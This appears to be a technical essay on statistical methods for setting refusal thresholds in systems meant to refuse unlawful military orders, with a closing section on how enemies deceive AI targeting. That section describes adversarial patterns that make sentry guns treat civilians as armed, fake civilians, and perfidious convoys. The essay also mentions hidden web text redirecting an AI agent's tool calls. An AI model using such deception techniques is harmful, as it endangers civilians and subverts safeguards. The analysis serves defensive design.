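Unlawful orders are hard to collect. If 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 real orders to find 199 unlawful ones, and about a million to find 999. Collections of target images have a similar gap. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes MSTAR, the American radar collection, as a key benchmark for three decades. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists its ten public classes: four types of armoured personnel carrier or scout car, two tanks, a self-propelled howitzer, an air defence vehicle, a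 truck and a bulldozer. None of the classes is an ambulance, a school or a group of civilians, which are the kinds of object a weapon most needs to recognise in order to hold fire.

A language model could write 999 unlawful orders in an afternoon, but the guarantee would then apply only to orders written by that model. FitzGerald and colleagues found that models refused AI-written variations less often than the veterans' originals, which suggests that AI-written cases and real ones are not exchangeable.

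### Who decides which orders are unlawful

There appears to be no public standard for who should label the calibration cases. Military lawyers, courts and experienced officers could each do it, but they would sometimes disagree. If the labellers include only manifestly unlawful orders, the guarantee covers only those, and not orders whose illegality depends on a close judgement about proportionality.

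*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) lists overlapping categories and labelling mistakes among the main reasons a program is uncertain. Labelling mistakes in the calibration set also move the threshold. Suppose 1 in 20 of the "unlawful" cases in the worked example are really lawful orders with typical lawful scores. These low scores use up part of the allowance for misses, so the threshold falls from 0.355 to about 0.05 and false refusals rise from 36% to 48%.

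The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If reviewers label subtle unlawful orders as lawful, those orders never enter the calibration set for missed refusals. They may also be the orders the machine is most likely to miss, in which case leaving them out makes the measured error rate too low. A set of orders drawn from complaints and investigations has a similar bias, because reported orders are probably more flagrant than unreported ones.

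### What the average conceals

The 5% is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn and the orders that might come next, but an army draws only one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives how much the true error rate varies between calibration sets, assuming independent draws. The rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which is wider when the calibration set has fewer cases.

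With 199 cases and 9 allowed misses, the formula puts the true missed refusal rate between about 2.8% and 7.8% for nine calibration sets in ten. The rate is above 5% for about 46% of all calibration sets. With 999 cases and 49 allowed misses, the range narrows to about 3.9% to 6.2%.

The guarantee covers the average over all orders, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of order. Suppose 90% of unlawful orders are obvious and the system fails to refuse 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and it fails to refuse 41%. The overall error rate is 5%, so the guarantee holds. But in a unit that receives mostly subtle unlawful orders, the system would carry out about two in five of those.

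A 5% guarantee for each individual order, given everything known about it, would be better. Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* that no method can provide this in full generality. An order with a new combination of features has no past cases to compare it with, so any claim about that order must rest on further assumptions.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

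Engineers can get a guarantee for each group of orders by running the algorithm on each group separately. They have already calibrated on unlawful orders alone, so the 5% applies to those orders and isn't averaged over the far more numerous lawful ones. They could also set one threshold for strikes near hospitals and another for the treatment of detainees, as long as the system can tell which group an order belongs to when it arrives.

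Each group needs its own cases. If engineers divide 199 cases as evenly as possible among ten groups, nine groups have 20 cases, one has 19, and none can allow a miss. Dividing them among eleven groups would leave ten of them with 18, and the system would have to refuse every order in those ten.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that call software tools. It sorts the fields in each call by their role and gives each role a separate threshold and error target. Roles with too few cases share a pooled threshold, whose guarantee holds only on average across the pool. According to the paper, several fields from one episode may be related, in which case counting each one separately overstates the evidence. Counting 50 unlawful orders from one commander on one day as 50 separate cases would have the same effect.

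Groups may also overlap, since a strike can be both at night and near a hospital. Blot and colleagues extended the method to overlapping groups and to thresholds that vary with the estimated difficulty of each case. They tested it on civilian data, including medical images.

### Learn-then-test

An army may want assurance about the particular threshold it will use. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set produces a threshold whose true error rate is at most α. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, at least nine calibration sets in ten would yield a threshold with a true error rate of at most 5%. The method requires independent draws from the same distribution, a somewhat stronger assumption than exchangeability.

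Engineers list candidate thresholds before they look at the calibration data. For each one, they calculate how likely they would be to see as few misses as they observed if the true missed refusal rate were above 5%. For 5 misses among 199 cases, this probability is at most 6.4%, which is below δ, so the threshold passes. For 6 misses, it could be as high as 12.7%, which is above δ, so the threshold fails.

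Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a threshold could then pass with at most 1 miss among the 199 cases. Fixed-sequence testing allows more misses. Engineers start with the most cautious threshold, move towards less cautious ones and stop at the first failure. They can test each threshold at the full δ of 10%, so 5 misses remain acceptable. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold.

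The table compares the number of misses that each guarantee allows.

| Unlawful cases in the calibration set | 5% on average | 5% with 90% probability | 0.1% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no threshold | refuse everything |
| 45 | 1 | 0 | refuse everything |
| 199 | 9 | 5 | refuse everything |
| 999 | 49 | 40 | 0 |

The stronger guarantee leads to more false refusals. With 5 allowed misses instead of 9, the threshold in the worked example would typically fall from about 0.36 to about 0.12, and the system would refuse about 45% of lawful orders instead of 36%. To be 90% sure of a missed refusal rate below 0.1%, engineers would need at least 2,302 unlawful cases.

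The original conformal risk control theorem limits the average error over all cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead describes the method as limiting, with high probability, the error among the outputs a system releases. A system can meet the first limit while exceeding the second, so buyers should check which guarantee a supplier means.

### Unlawful orders among those carried out

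A commander might care less about the missed refusal rate, which is the share of unlawful orders that the machine carries out, than about how many of the orders it carries out are unlawful. In the worked example, the machine carries out 5 of the 100 unlawful orders and about 63,800 of the lawful ones. The missed refusal rate is 5%, but only about 1 in 12,800 of the orders it carries out is unlawful.

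The second rate is a poor target when unlawful orders are rare. A machine that never refused would carry out all 100,000 orders, of which only 0.1% are unlawful, well below a target of 5%. The second rate also depends on how common unlawful orders are, unlike the missed refusal rate. If 1 in 20 orders were unlawful, about 1 in 240 of the orders carried out at the same threshold would be unlawful.

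Designers of civilian systems often use this kind of target because they care about the quality of the answers the systems give. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, limits errors to a set share, such as 5%, of the questions a model answers. This makes sense when wrong answers are common and a refusal does little harm.

The error rate among accepted cases is also harder to guarantee. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) points out that this rate is a ratio whose denominator, the number of accepted cases, varies by chance. The ratio also may not fall steadily as the system becomes more cautious, so the basic algorithm doesn't apply. Learn-then-test can handle this by computing the error only on accepted cases. Yu and Liu's method also guarantees a minimum share of accepted cases, which stops a system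 from meeting its error target by refusing almost everything. If no setting meets both requirements, the method reports that the task is infeasible.

### Two error rates and two thresholds

An army would probably want to limit false refusals as well. In the worked example, no single threshold keeps both error rates at or below 5%, because one limit requires a threshold of 0.355 or lower and the other requires 1.645 or higher. For such a threshold to exist, the averages of the two curves would have to be at least 3.29 apart, but they are 2 apart.

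Combining the two errors into one loss doesn't solve the problem, because the total falls and then rises as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses of this shape, the algorithm's expected loss can be close to the maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that the expected loss can exceed the target only by a limited amount if engineers choose from a fixed list of thresholds and have enough cases. With 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. But their theorem requires at least one threshold whose true expected loss meets the target, and no threshold does when the curves overlap too much.

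Another option is to refer some orders to a human, using two thresholds. Engineers use unlawful cases to set the lower threshold, at about 0.355, and lawful cases to set the upper one, at about 1.645. The system refers orders that score between them.

| Order | Carried out | Referred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 63.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% |
| Unlawful | 5.0% | 31.1% | 63.9% |

Both guarantees now hold for what the machine does alone, but they do not cover the human's decisions. If a tired officer approved every referred order, 36.1% of unlawful orders would go ahead, the same share as with a single threshold of 1.645. The officer would receive about 31,100 of every 100,000 orders, of which 31 would be unlawful, so whether the scheme is practical may depend on the workload.

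The error rate is also higher among the orders that the machine decides than among all orders. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive a formula for this higher rate. In the worked example, it amounts to dividing 5% by 68.9%, the share of orders that the machine doesn't refer, so the machine carries out 7.3% of the unlawful orders it handles alone.

If the curves were 4 apart, the lower threshold would be 2.355, above the upper one, which would still be 1.645. Any single threshold between those values would meet both targets, so the machine would not need to refer anything.

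### Published tests

There appears to be no published use of conformal risk control in military target recognition or in a machine that refuses orders. Researchers have applied related methods to nearby problems. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor whose alerts can be set to a chosen miss rate. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) puts error bounds on the position of a runway in aerial images. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) deals with forecasts of deaths in war.

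The closest published test of a refusal threshold is *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which compares four ways of setting a threshold for programs that detect phishing and spam emails. The target was a false-positive rate of 1%, or at most 1 legitimate email flagged in 100. This corresponds to a limit on false refusals, so the researchers calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, which are much easier to collect than unlawful orders. The scores came from BERT, an older language model that they trained for the task, and from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they used without further training.

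With the conformal threshold, all three models flagged less than 1% of legitimate emails. The other methods, including temperature scaling, were off target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, mostly because of Claude, which flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails under each of them and 0.8% under the conformal threshold. For BERT, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data also met the target, at 0.8%.

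Claude and GPT-4o did worse because they gave only 11 and 10 different scores, while BERT gave 1,176. With so few scores, the threshold can move only in large jumps. The conformal method set it on the safe side, so it missed more bad emails. Claude's detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, and GPT-4o's from 88.7% to 56.4%. Based on those results, Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this task. In a separate run with some randomness in the model's answers, averaging three scores per email instead of using one raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false positives still near 0.5%. A military assistant that rates orders from 0 to 10 would probably have the same problem.

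The test also shows how the guarantee depends on exchangeability. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the Enron collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another. With the same 1% target, BERT flagged 2.1% of them.

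## Adjusting the guarantee when conditions change

When field cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, a 5% guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far conditions have shifted. Engineers can sometimes restore it in full by reweighting old cases or by adjusting the threshold as results come in, but several of these methods work only if someone later finds out which orders were unlawful.

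### What remains if nobody adjusts anything

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The machine carries out an unlawful order if the order scores below the refusal threshold. If this happens at most 5% of the time under calibration conditions, it happens in the field at most 5% of the time plus the distance between the calibration and field distributions. A distance of 0.01 therefore weakens a 5% guarantee to 6%, and a 0.1% guarantee to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

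*Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the paper on AI agents that call software tools, uses this bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a looser one that adds the distance once for every calibration case. With 199 cases and a distance of 0.01, the looser bound adds 199 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. The tighter bound applies if the new order is independent of the calibration cases.

Even the tighter bound covers the worst possible shift of a given size, so the true error is usually lower. When smoke moves the average score of unlawful orders from 2 to 1.2, the distance is 0.31 and the bound is 36%, but the true missed refusal rate is 19.9%.

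A second bound depends on how much more common each kind of unlawful order becomes. If no kind is more than *w* times as common in the field as under calibration conditions, the error is at most *w* times α. Suppose again that the machine misses 1% of obvious unlawful orders and 41% of subtle ones, and that subtle ones make up 10% of the total. If their share triples to 30%, the true error rate is 13%. This bound gives 15%, and the total variation bound gives 25%. The gap between the two bounds is wider for stricter targets. At a target of 0.1%, the same shift would give bounds of 0.3% and 20.1%.

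However, the ratio *w* may have no upper limit. In the smoke example, unlawful orders at the threshold are 2.7 times as common as before, those with a score of −1 are 8 times as common, and the ratio keeps rising as scores fall. Both bounds also require engineers to know how unlawful orders in particular have changed, and they tend not to have this information.

### Drift measured in AI tool calls

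*Beyond Aggregate Risk* measured this kind of drift in civilian software. An agent that sends an email fills in fields such as the recipient and the body. Text hidden in a web page may trick the agent into changing the recipient, so a filter scores each field for signs of this. For fields that decide where an action goes, the budget allowed the filter to pass a wrongly altered value at most 2% of the time.

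The researchers then made the filter's scores noisier in nine stages without changing the thresholds. With a single threshold for all kinds of field, violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, and only one stage stayed within budget. With a separate fixed threshold for each kind, violations passed 2% once the total variation distance reached about 0.41, where the bound would have permitted 43%. Violations correlated only weakly with the distance (0.19 for the single threshold and 0.10 for the separate ones), because the distance measures how much the scores have changed, not whether they have moved towards the dangerous side of the threshold.

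Separate thresholds for obvious and subtle unlawful orders keep the guarantee valid when only the mix of the two changes. If a machine misses at most 5% of each kind, it misses at most 5% of any mixture. An overall limit can allow a much higher rate in a rare group. In the tool-call data, the fields that decide where an action goes make up about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of those fields. To guarantee 1% for that group, engineers would have to set the overall limit at 0.12%.

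In eight tests with unfamiliar models and attacks, separate thresholds always stayed within the 2% budget. A single threshold from conformal risk control did so in 57.5% of tests on average. The separate thresholds stayed within the budget partly because they were so strict that they let no violations through. Agents completed only 9.9% of their tasks when the filter rejected every suspicious call, compared with 35.1% without a filter.

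### Reweighting the calibration set

An army may have few labelled cases from the field, but it can log every order its machines receive. Weighted conformal risk control uses these unlabelled orders to correct the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the three-step calculation.

1. Engineers estimate how many times as common each kind of order is in the field as it was under calibration conditions. This ratio is the order's weight, *w*. They usually obtain it by training a program to tell old orders from new ones.
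2. They multiply the loss of each calibration case by its weight, so that cases typical of the field count for more.
3. When a new order *x* arrives, the system gives it the largest possible loss, B, multiplied by its own weight. It then uses the highest refusal threshold that satisfies

(Σ w(Xᵢ)·Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)·B) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss of calibration case *i* at setting λ. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

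Suppose night strikes made up 10% of orders under calibration conditions and make up 30% in the field. Each night case then has a weight of 30/10, or 3, and each day case has a weight of 70/90, or 0.78. If the calibration set has 19 night cases and 180 day cases, the weights add up to 197. A new night order brings the total to 200, and 5% of that is 10. The new order uses 3 of the 10, leaving 7 for misses in the calibration set. Two missed night cases and one missed day case would use nearly all of the 7. The unweighted rule would have allowed nine misses of any kind.

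With correct weights, the expected error in the field is at most α, provided that the same input has the same probability of being unlawful in the field as in calibration. Engineers need the ratio among unlawful orders, but without labels they can measure it only among all orders. Under the same condition, the two ratios differ only by a constant, which cancels out of the formula.

This requirement is not met in the smoke-filled city if the score is the only input, because an order with a low score is more likely to be unlawful in smoke than in clear air. The weights would have to account for smoke, which works only if some calibration cases contain it.

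If none of the calibration cases involve smoke, reweighting cannot help, because giving clear-weather cases more weight adds no information about smoky ones. The weight of a smoky order is then infinite. With exact weights, the method would at least fail safely, because a new order with a very large weight uses up the whole allowance and the system refuses it. With 199 calibration cases whose weights average 1, the system would refuse any order of a kind more than about 10 times as common in the field as in those cases. Estimated weights may not provide this protection.

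### How reweighting can fail silently

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reweighting on four civilian programs that flag harmful prompts. The reweighting started when an alarm detected a change in the scores. The estimated weights were useless for three of the programs, and the software gave no warning.

To estimate the weights, the software compared the programs' internal representations (long lists of numbers) of old and new prompts. It separated the two groups perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of resembling the new traffic, and every weight fell to the minimum that the software allowed. The calibration prompts therefore all counted equally, as they would have without reweighting.

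When each prompt's list has more numbers than there are prompts, a program can almost always find a rule that perfectly separates two groups of prompts, even if they are random halves of the same collection. Perfect separation therefore does not prove that the old and new prompts had nothing in common.

Leong got better results by compressing each list to 32 numbers. The programs in this test output a set of possible answers, and the share of sets that contained the right answer rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this for only one of the study's five kinds of shift, changes over time, and calls the method a heuristic without a guarantee. If old and new prompts really do not overlap, compression might just hide the gap. Engineers can at least check whether the weights vary, since the failure in this study left them all the same.

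### Calibrating again on field cases

Labelled cases from the field solve the problem directly, because the new threshold is then set using data from the conditions in which the machine works. But, as in the smoke-filled city, new labels do not improve the score. In one experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the filter could no longer rely on attackers' exact words. Recalibration held violations to 0.04%, but the filter then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

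Field cases arrive a few at a time, and engineers may want to recompute the threshold after each batch. Each recalculation is another chance to get a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that with a safety margin designed for a single calculation, this will happen repeatedly, however large the calibration set becomes. The paper's own margin ensures that, with a chosen probability, every threshold in the series meets the target.

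The extra assurance requires more data. For a 5% target and 90% probability, its formula allows no threshold with fewer than 111 unlawful cases. It allows 1 miss among 199 cases and 26 among 999, whereas learn-then-test, which covers a single calculation, allows 5 and 40. All the cases must also come from the same distribution as the orders the machine will receive, or engineers must know the exact weights. An army that moves to a different kind of war may have to start collecting cases again.

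### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about where cases come from. The system keeps a working level, αₜ, and sets its threshold to miss that share of the calibration cases. After each labelled case it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the system made an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target, and γ is the step size. To control missed refusals, the system updates only on unlawful orders. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each missed refusal lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points and each correct refusal raises it by 0.05 points. If the level falls to zero or below, the system refuses everything.

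After T labelled cases, the average error differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

For a starting level of 5% and 1,000 labelled cases, the bound is 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points. This figure comes from the possibility that the system makes too few errors, so the average error cannot reach the 14.6% that the bound alone would allow. Adding up the updates shows that the average error exceeds the target by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), where αₜ₊₁ is now the level after the last case. The level cannot fall below −0.01, because a system that refuses everything misses nothing. The excess is therefore at most 0.06/10, or 0.6 points.

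The machine can fail disastrously even when its average error rate is good. Suppose it correctly refuses 950 obvious unlawful orders in a row. The level rises to 52.5% and the threshold from 0.355 to about 2.06. If the next 50 unlawful orders are subtle ones that score below 0.3, the machine carries out all 50, perhaps in a single battle, yet its average error over the 1,000 orders is exactly 5%.

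Early errors cause the opposite problem. Six misses in a row lower the level from 5% to −0.7%. The machine then refuses every order until it has refused about 14 more unlawful ones and someone has confirmed that each was unlawful. If 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, it would refuse about 14,000 orders before reaching that point.

### Tests that remain valid at every moment

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, want an error limit that holds throughout a deployment, not only on average in the long run. In their example, a hospital allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its language model releases. The system withholds an answer if the model's confidence is too low, and a separate program, the verifier, marks each answer right or wrong. The military equivalent of this error rate is the share of carried-out orders that are unlawful, which differs from the missed refusal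 rate.

The method tests each of 15 candidate thresholds by betting that it is safe, using an imaginary bankroll that starts at 1. With a 5% error budget and a bet of 0.5, each right answer the threshold would release multiplies the bankroll by 1.025, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of the answers are wrong, the expected factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more are wrong, the bankroll tends to shrink.

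Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, implies that an unsafe threshold's bankroll has at most a 1 in 300 chance of ever reaching 300. The software certifies any threshold whose bankroll reaches 300, and the system uses the most permissive certified threshold. The system releases nothing until the software has certified a threshold. At the settings in the main experiments, the theory guarantees with at least 80% probability that the error rate never exceeds the budget by more than a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

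This argument doesn't need exchangeability, but a certificate can go out of date. The guarantee assumes that a safe threshold stays safe, or that its error rate drifts by no more than a declared amount, in which case the bound grows by that amount. A second version of the method cancels all certificates at set intervals and needs about 100 to 400 cases to issue new ones.

The method also needs long error-free records when the error budget is small. It bases the size of each bet on past results, and with a 5% budget its formula gives a bet of only about 0.055 even after a perfect record. At that rate, certifying a threshold would take about 2,000 correct answers in a row. In the worked example, a machine that never refuses has an error rate of only 0.1%, so a commander might want a budget of 0.01%. The same formula would then require more than 500 million orders without an error, and even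 the largest bet the mathematics permits would require about 57,000.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method ten times on each of 16 combinations of question order and error budget, using medical exam questions and school mathematics problems. Thirteen combinations had hostile orders, such as easy questions before hard ones, and three had random orders.

| Method | Combinations over budget in at least one run | Combinations with no answer released | Average final error rate |
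|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4.2% |
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16.0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 13.7% |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 25.3% |

According to the abstract, the method achieves "non-refusing deployment" on every test, yet in nine of the 16 it never released an answer. Khosravi and Huo use an unusual definition, in which a rule is non-refusing if it uses a safe threshold whenever one exists. A system that withholds every answer therefore still qualifies if no threshold is safe, which was probably the case in most of the nine tests. Eight of the 16 tests used medical questions with a budget of 5% or 10%. The model got 31.5% of those questions wrong, and in the main experiments the method never released an answer to them at either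 budget.

Elsewhere, however, the paper says that a useful method must release some answers in every test. This one released none in nine combinations, and each of those counts as a zero in the average error rate. In the seven combinations where the system released answers, the error rate averaged about 7.3%. The evidence that it stays within budget while doing useful work therefore comes only from those seven.

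The count of budget violations can also be lenient. In a live test on mathematics problems with a 40% budget, the running error rate reached 57.7% in one run, but Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because they allowed for the theorem's margin. An army might not accept an error rate that far over budget, even in the first week of use.

### The missing truth about refused orders

The methods differ in what they need to learn from the field.

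| Method | Information needed from the field | Availability in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold with a bound | How far unlawful orders have changed | Rarely known |
| Separate thresholds | Which group each order belongs to | Often known, for example from the target type |
| Reweighting | Unlabelled orders that overlap with old ones | Orders are plentiful, overlap is uncertain |
| Recalibration | A representative set of labelled orders | Late, if at all |
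| Adaptive conformal inference | A prompt verdict on every unlawful order | Very unlikely |
| Conformal Selective Acting | A verdict on every order or a random sample | Only with planned reviews |

Verdicts are slow even in civilian use. Leong notes that labels for safety filters typically don't arrive in real time, so operators may discover a problem only after days or weeks. If verdicts on strikes take months, the threshold will be based on conditions that no longer exist.

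Refused orders are even harder to assess, because there is no strike site for investigators to examine and nobody may ever learn who was in the building. The problem is smaller when lawfulness depends on what the commander knew at the time, because a lawyer can judge that later from the records.

Suppose investigators give verdicts only on orders the machine carried out. In the worked example of 100,000 orders, they would find the 5 unlawful orders it carried out and none of the 95 it refused, so every unlawful order they knew about would be a miss. Adaptive conformal inference would lower its level after each miss and never raise it, and after six misses the machine would refuse everything permanently.

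Engineers might try to fill the gap by counting every refusal as correct. Most refusals are of lawful orders, so this would wrongly count thousands of them as successes, and the machine's threshold would rise until it settled at about 2.3. At that threshold, the machine would carry out 61% of unlawful orders, while its records would show the target missed refusal rate of 5%.

Conformal Selective Acting also needs verdicts on the answers it withholds. If the verifier checks only released answers, the software cannot certify a more permissive threshold, and a system that starts out releasing nothing may never release anything. Khosravi and Huo show that checking a random sample is enough in theory, but the smaller the sample, the longer certification takes. In a test with a 40% budget, checking one answer in ten instead of all of them delayed the first certificate from about 70 answers to about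 705. The number of runs that went over budget rose from 1 to 6 out of 20.

An army can't carry out suspicious orders just to see whether they were unlawful. It could have lawyers review a random tenth of all refusals. In the worked example, that would be about 3,600 files for every 100,000 orders, including 9 or 10 unlawful orders that the machine had caught. To find the ones it missed, the lawyers would also have to review a tenth of the orders it carried out, about 6,400 more files, and they would find an average of one unlawful order in every 12,800 files.

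## How an enemy can cause wrong refusals and wrong compliance

An enemy can raise a machine's refusal score for a lawful attack until the machine refuses, for example by making an arms depot appear to be full of civilians. The enemy can also lower the score for an unlawful attack until the machine goes ahead, by making protected people or objects look like targets.

The table shows the results of the worked example when the scores move in the direction the enemy wants and the threshold stays at 0.355.

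| Size of the enemy's push | Lawful attacks refused, if scores go up | Unlawful attacks carried out, if scores go down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 5.0% |
| 1 point | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| 2 points | 95.0% | 63.9% |

A cautious threshold makes it easier for the enemy to cause wrong refusals. With a push of one point, the enemy stops about three lawful attacks in four but gets only about one unlawful attack in four carried out. If engineers raised the threshold to 1.645, the two columns of figures would swap. The choice of threshold therefore affects which kind of deception is easier for the enemy.

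The enemy could interfere only with orders to attack its most valuable depots, which would hardly change the overall false refusal rate.

### Invented civilians and false medics

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines a weapon that cancels an attack when it detects too many civilians near the target. An enemy who knows this makes the weapon's software detect dozens of civilians around a military compound when none are there. Some lawyers think that highly autonomous weapons must be able to hold fire in this way, so the enemy would be exploiting a safeguard that the law may require.

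The enemy keeps its compound without putting civilians in danger, whereas real human shields would be at risk. The attacker loses a lawful strike and may never find out why. Civilians may suffer later, because a commander who suspects that many detected civilians are fake will want to raise the threshold. If the enemy added two points to the score of every lawful attack, raising the threshold by two points would bring false refusals back to 36.1%. The machine would then carry out 63.9% of unlawful orders, including attacks on civilians who were really there.

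Kwik's shorter article, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), describes two ways to protect soldiers from an autonomous tank. The tank's software can be made to miss them entirely or to classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Either way, the soldiers can walk up to the tank and destroy or capture it. Only the second method causes a refusal, because in the first the tank detects no one it could refuse to attack.

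In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a convoy on a contested road at dusk. It transmits humanitarian codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system recommends against attacking it, and the system that controls the weapons accepts the recommendation. Minutes later, the convoy of unmanned vehicles launches armed drones, which kill some of the defenders.

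One narrow definition of AI-on-AI perfidy requires someone to deliberately simulate a protected status, design the simulation to work on the other side's recognition software, obtain restraint by doing so, and then exploit that restraint to harm people. A machine is immune to some older tricks because it feels no pity at the sight of a wounded soldier. But it applies the same rule every time, so an enemy can learn how it behaves and repeat a successful deception against every machine that runs the same software.

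Referring doubtful cases to a human would not have saved the defenders in this scenario. All the evidence about the convoy pointed the same way, so the score would probably have been above both the referral threshold and the refusal threshold.

### Sentry guns turned on townspeople

Kwik illustrates the second aim with a fictional story. An occupying army, Alpha, guards a small town with AI-controlled sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns kill dozens of people walking home from the market. All of them are carrying toy turtles that a vendor handed out. Alpha's opponent, Beta, had put a pattern on the shells that caused the guns' software to classify the toys as rifles.

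In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% confidence, even when they turned it around. The classifier was a civilian program from almost a decade ago, so the test shows that such an error is possible, but not how easily an enemy could cause it in a current weapon.

A rule of refusing when unsure would not have helped the townspeople in Kwik's story, because the software assigns high confidence to its detection of armed fighters. It may lawfully attack such fighters, so the refusal score falls. In smoke, by contrast, a well-designed machine may at least detect that its evidence is poor.

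Beta gains from the deaths because they discredit the occupier. Public anger also forces Alpha to withdraw guns that otherwise worked well. Beta needs only a printer and some skilled people, so a much weaker side could use the same tactic.

An enemy may also cause civilian deaths without wanting them. It might only want the machine to fire at something other than the enemy's troops, and not care whether that is a bus or a tree. Kwik compares this to British deception in the Second World War, when false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect Germany's intended targets.

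The easiest attack, technically, is to cause errors of any kind rather than one particular error. This may be enough if the enemy only wants the other side to lose faith in the machine and switch it off. No refusal threshold prevents this, because an army might give up on a machine that refuses too much as readily as on one that kills the wrong people.

A score for unlawfulness may also miss some disasters. Kwik describes a tank that classifies friendly tanks as hostile because an enemy has corrupted its software. Firing on one's own side does not normally violate the law of war, so a machine built to refuse unlawful orders might not refuse an order to attack those tanks.

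Kwik calls the sentry guns' error a false positive, because the software detected a fighter who wasn't there. The error is also a missed refusal. In research on language models, "false positive" means the opposite error, in which a safety filter blocks a harmless request.

### Ruses, perfidy and protected emblems

The law of war permits most deception. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses.

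Perfidy is the main exception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. A fighter commits perfidy by leading the adversary to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a combatant who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, customary law contains the same prohibition and extends it to civil wars.

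States disagree about how far the prohibition goes. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and its law of war manual suggests that false claims of protection may be permissible when made to capture enemy personnel. Watts (2014) argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that states have adopted increasingly narrow definitions, and that a principle that once guided soldiers now suits lawyers and courts better.

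A separate rule, Article 38, prohibits the misuse of protective emblems such as the red cross, even when the misuse harms and deceives no one. A supply convoy that displayed a false red cross and drove past the enemy's guns without firing would break this rule but not Article 37.

Some of the cases above are hard to classify. Kwik's first instinct is that inventing civilians around a compound is not human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger. He compares it to spreading a rumour that people live next to an arms depot, though he accepts that lawyers could argue either way. He does not doubt that Beta acted illegally by handing out the turtles, because it used Alpha's guns to attack civilians. Kwik would also count a deception as an attack if the deceiver could foresee that it would make the machine fire indiscriminately, even if the deceiver did not want that result. This goes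 further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts.

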